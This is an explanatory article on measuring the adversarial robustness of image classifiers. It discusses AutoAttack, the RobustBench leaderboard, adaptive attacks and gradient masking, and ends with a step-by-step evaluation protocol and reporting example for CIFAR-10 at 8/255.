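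RobustBench lists a CIFAR-10 model from the same paper with a proved robust accuracy of 32.24% and an AutoAttack accuracy of 32.64%. The difference is 40 images that AutoAttack didn't break but that haven't been proved robust. These two cases are good evidence that AutoAttack can get very close to the true robust accuracy. But Zhang and colleagues trained both models to be easy to verify, and the CIFAR-10 model classifies only 44.7% of clean images correctly. The leaderboard gives no proved lower bound for its top models, so AutoAttack's remaining error on them is unknown.

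### Why a fixed test helps

The main reason to use the same test for every model is to make the results comparable. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, a 2025 paper on single-step training, reports 51.31% robust accuracy for its method under 50 steps of PGD, but 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. The model by Mądry and colleagues gets 44.04% under AutoAttack. The new method is therefore 1.6 points behind when both models are tested with AutoAttack, but would appear about seven points ahead if its PGD figure were used instead.

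A fixed test such as AutoAttack also prevents the people who built a defence from choosing the attack settings. They have usually spent months making the defence work, so a failed attack looks like success to them. Carlini and colleagues advise researchers to change their mindset and try as hard as they can to break their own defence. This is difficult, and readers can't easily check whether it was done, but anyone can rerun AutoAttack.

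Direct evidence also shows that AutoAttack works well on adversarially trained models. Its developers also ran the MultiTargeted attack on 11 CIFAR-10 models from RobustBench. The lowest known robust accuracy for these models is at most 0.13 points below AutoAttack's figure.

### Where a fixed test fails

Anyone developing a defence can run a public test such as AutoAttack as often as they like. Suppose a research group tries 20 variants of an idea and keeps the one with the highest AutoAttack figure. Some variants will score well because they are robust and others because they interfere with these particular attacks. Selecting by score favours both kinds, even if nobody intends to deceive.

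Carlini and colleagues argued in 2019 that running existing attacks with default settings isn't enough, because those attacks and settings were developed on earlier defences. They called for adaptive attacks, which an evaluator designs after studying how the defence works. Tramèr and colleagues made the case more forcefully in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020). Several defence papers had by then tried their own adaptive evaluations, but new attacks still broke many of the defences. Croce and Hein likewise describe AutoAttack as a minimal test for a new defence, not the ultimate attack.

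An adaptive attack often uses ordinary PGD with a different loss. Suppose a defence rejects any input whose suspicion score s is above a threshold τ. Standard PGD may fool the classifier and still fail, because the defence rejects the result. The attacker can instead maximise

$$L_{\text{margin}}(x+\delta)-\lambda\,\max\big(0,\ s(x+\delta)-\tau\big)$$

with λ setting how much weight to put on avoiding rejection. The projection and the steps stay the same. An evaluator would try several values of λ and count a picture as broken if any of them produces an error that the defence accepts.

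RobustBench shows how much such attacks can change the result. For each model, the leaderboard gives the AutoAttack figure and the lowest robust accuracy anyone has reported. The two figures differ by more than half a percentage point for four of the 98 robust CIFAR-10 models in the l∞ ranking.

| Defence | AutoAttack | Best known | Attack behind the lower figure | Best known figure for the base model |
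|---|---|---|---|---|
| MeanSparse, larger model | 75.28% | 73.10% | Auto-PGD with BPDA | 73.71% |
| MeanSparse, smaller model | 72.08% | 68.94% | Auto-PGD with BPDA | 71.07% |
| Neural ODE block | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus perturbations from the base model | 66.56% |
| k-winners-take-all | 18.50% | 7.40% | Square Attack with 30 restarts, and Auto-PGD | none |

The first three defences each add a component to a network that others had already trained adversarially. MeanSparse, for instance, suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. In all three cases, the defended network's robustness figure is higher than the base model's under AutoAttack but lower under the adapted attack, so the apparent gain was probably an artefact of testing with AutoAttack.

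AutoAttack can warn the evaluator when its result looks unreliable. RobustBench marks the figures for the Neural ODE and k-winners-take-all models as potentially unreliable, but not those for MeanSparse. The absence of a warning is therefore only weak evidence that a figure is reliable.

For most of the other 94 models, the best known figure is the AutoAttack figure. That may mean only that nobody has submitted a stronger attack, so these models don't show that AutoAttack is nearly always right. Croce and colleagues invite outside researchers to submit adaptive evaluations, to discourage defences that are fitted to the test. The leaderboard also excludes some kinds of defence, to keep out those that merely disable gradient attacks.

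### The leaderboard in 2026

A model from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) ranks first for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% robust accuracy. Its training used 300 million synthetic images. The larger MeanSparse model is second with 73.10% robust accuracy, and a smaller network from the first-place model's paper is third with 71.59%.

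The order of the models depends on whether they are ranked by AutoAttack figure or by best known figure. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model, with an AutoAttack figure of 75.28%. The leaderboard ranks models by the best known figure, which is the right one to use because every valid error counts, no matter who found it. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) accordingly lists the 2024 leader as number one. The newest of the 98 models in Bunzel's July 2026 survey dates from 2024.

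Bunzel's main complaint is that robustness papers report clean and robust accuracy for the defended model, but rarely the accuracy of a comparable model with ordinary training. On the CIFAR-10 l∞ leaderboard, the robust models' clean accuracy is on average 7.6 points below that of an ordinary model with the same or a similar architecture. Readers need the ordinary model's accuracy to judge whether a defence is worth using, and measuring it doesn't require an attack.

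### Objections from 2025 and 2026

AutoAttack is still the usual choice for reporting robustness. As recently as September 2026, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* described it as the standard tool behind RobustBench. It has recently been criticized for several reasons.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2025), which compares image classifiers on many qualities, uses FGSM and PGD instead of AutoAttack because AutoAttack reduced nearly all models without adversarial training to below 10% accuracy. It also cites earlier criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. The low accuracies are correct, since those models do have errors almost everywhere in the perturbation ball. A weaker attack spreads the scores out again, but the differences partly reflect how well each model resists a short search. A better way to rank models without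 adversarial training is to keep the strong attack and shrink the perturbation budget. Detectability matters only if the threat model includes a detector.

*Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) calls evaluation at a single ε brittle and argues for curves of robust accuracy against budget. Two models can both have 50% robust accuracy at 8/255 while one has 80% at 4/255 and the other has 60%, a difference that the 8/255 figure alone doesn't show. The paper proposes combining minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that causes an error. Once the evaluator has that distance for every picture, sorting the distances gives the whole curve. The evaluator can also get a rougher curve by running PGD at several budgets. Starting with the smallest budget saves computation, because a picture that fails at 4/255 also fails at 8/255 and needs no further attack.

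Other papers shorten the test. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits FAB as too weak to matter on its models and uses a fixed quarter of the test images. Its figures are about half a point higher than the leaderboard's. Omitting an attack can only raise the figure, but using a random quarter of the images can move it either way, typically by about 0.8 points at 70% accuracy. The shorter test is acceptable for comparing models within one paper, because they are all tested on the same images with the same attacks, but its results aren't directly comparable with leaderboard figures.

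Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, but this may be the easiest problem to solve. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) is a benchmark in which language models have to break published defences on their own. Each attack must produce 1,000 altered images within the usual budgets, and the benchmark measures the defence's accuracy on them. The most effective approach was to have the language model write code for a standard attack such as PGD, test it against the defence, and improve it repeatedly. A few lines of code can check whether each image stays within the budget and fools the defence, so evaluators don't have to trust the language model's reasoning. If this works reliably, they could routinely run an adaptive attack on every new defence.

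### A protocol for CIFAR-10 at 8/255

The following protocol is for a deterministic classifier and an l∞ budget. Its thresholds are judgements based on the results above, and an evaluator with a good reason can change them.

The evaluator first loads all 10,000 test images with colour values from 0 to 1 and puts any normalisation inside the model. The network must be in evaluation mode, with dropout off and batch-normalisation statistics fixed, because otherwise its predictions may be random or depend on the other images in the batch. Images that the model misclassifies without an attack count as errors and don't need to be attacked. Before the long runs, the evaluator runs the diagnostic checks for failed attacks and tests the small grid of step sizes. The settings below assume that ε/4 works best in that grid.

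The table gives the attacks in order, and their cost for a model that has 90% clean accuracy and ends with 60% robust accuracy.

| Order | Attack | Settings | Passes per surviving picture | Passes for 6,000 survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | PGD, cross-entropy | 100 steps of 2/255 from the original picture | 200 | 1.2 million |
| 2 | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 100 iterations, one random start | 200 | 1.2 million |
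| 3 | Auto-PGD, targeted DLR | nine targets, 100 iterations each | 1,800 | 10.8 million |
| 4 | Targeted FAB | nine targets, 100 iterations each | at least 1,800 | at least 10.8 million |
| 5 | Square Attack | 5,000 queries | 5,000 | 30 million |
| 6 | PGD, margin loss | ten random starts, 100 steps of 2/255 each | 2,000 | 12 million |
| 7 | Adaptive attack | depends on the defence | varies | varies |

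Rows 2 to 5 are standard AutoAttack. The first six attacks take at least 66 million passes, about as many as 660 epochs of CIFAR-10 training. The computing time is lower than that comparison suggests because Square Attack needs only forward passes, which are faster than backward passes. Images that the model misclassifies under attack add little to the total, since the first attack succeeds on most of them within a few steps.

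The order of the attacks affects the amount of computation, but not which pictures a given attack could break. Running Square Attack first, on all 9,000 correctly classified pictures, could take up to 45 million passes instead of 30 million.

Four stopping rules keep the work under control:

- A picture leaves the queue at its first error, once the code has confirmed that the perturbation is within the budget and that the model gets the altered picture wrong on a fresh pass.
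- A fixed-step PGD run ends at the first repeated point, as Doldo and colleagues suggest.
- Attack 6 repeats in batches of ten starts until a batch breaks fewer than ten new pictures, or 0.1% of the test set.
- If attacks 4 and 5 together lower the figure by more than half a point, the evaluator stops and looks for gradient masking before going on.

The seventh attack takes the most thought to choose. If a network differs from an ordinary one only in its training, the loss is probably smooth and the first six attacks may be enough. Carlini and colleagues would still add a transfer attack, which uses perturbations made on another network, because it can succeed where the model's own gradients are misleading. If a defence adds a component, the evaluator should at least attack the same network without it and try the resulting perturbations on the full defence. That check would have exposed the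 Neural ODE model's weakness. If the component has a zero or misleading derivative, BPDA comes next, as it did for MeanSparse.

A smaller test set saves computation but makes the figure less precise. At 60% robust accuracy, the 95% margin of error is about one point with 10,000 images and three points with 1,000. This margin only accounts for the choice of test images and doesn't include errors that the attacks missed.

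### What to write down

Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to report every attack and its settings, especially the number of iterations, and to release the code and trained model. They prefer a short table of different, well-tuned attacks to a long table of nearly identical ones. One paragraph is enough for the essentials, as in the example below, which uses invented results.

> The model has 90.12% clean accuracy and at most 60.15% robust accuracy on all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures, under white-box l∞ attacks with ε = 8/255. An ordinarily trained network with the same architecture has 95.4% clean accuracy. Colour values run from 0 to 1, and normalisation is part of the model. Any wrong class counts as an error, and a picture counts as robust only if every attack failed on it. PGD with the cross-entropy loss, run for 100 steps of 2/255 from the original picture with no restarts, left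 62.31% of the pictures correctly classified. Adding standard AutoAttack lowered this to 60.26%. Adding PGD with the margin loss, run for 100 steps of 2/255 from each of ten uniform random starts, broke four more pictures and lowered it to 60.22%. Adding perturbations made on the same network without the defence lowered it to 60.15%. All attacks checked for misclassification at every step. The code, the weights and a list of the surviving pictures are public.

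Published evaluations rarely include the list of surviving pictures, though it takes almost no space. With that list, another researcher can attack only the 6,015 remaining pictures and combine the results exactly. A single new error lowers the figure to 60.14%.
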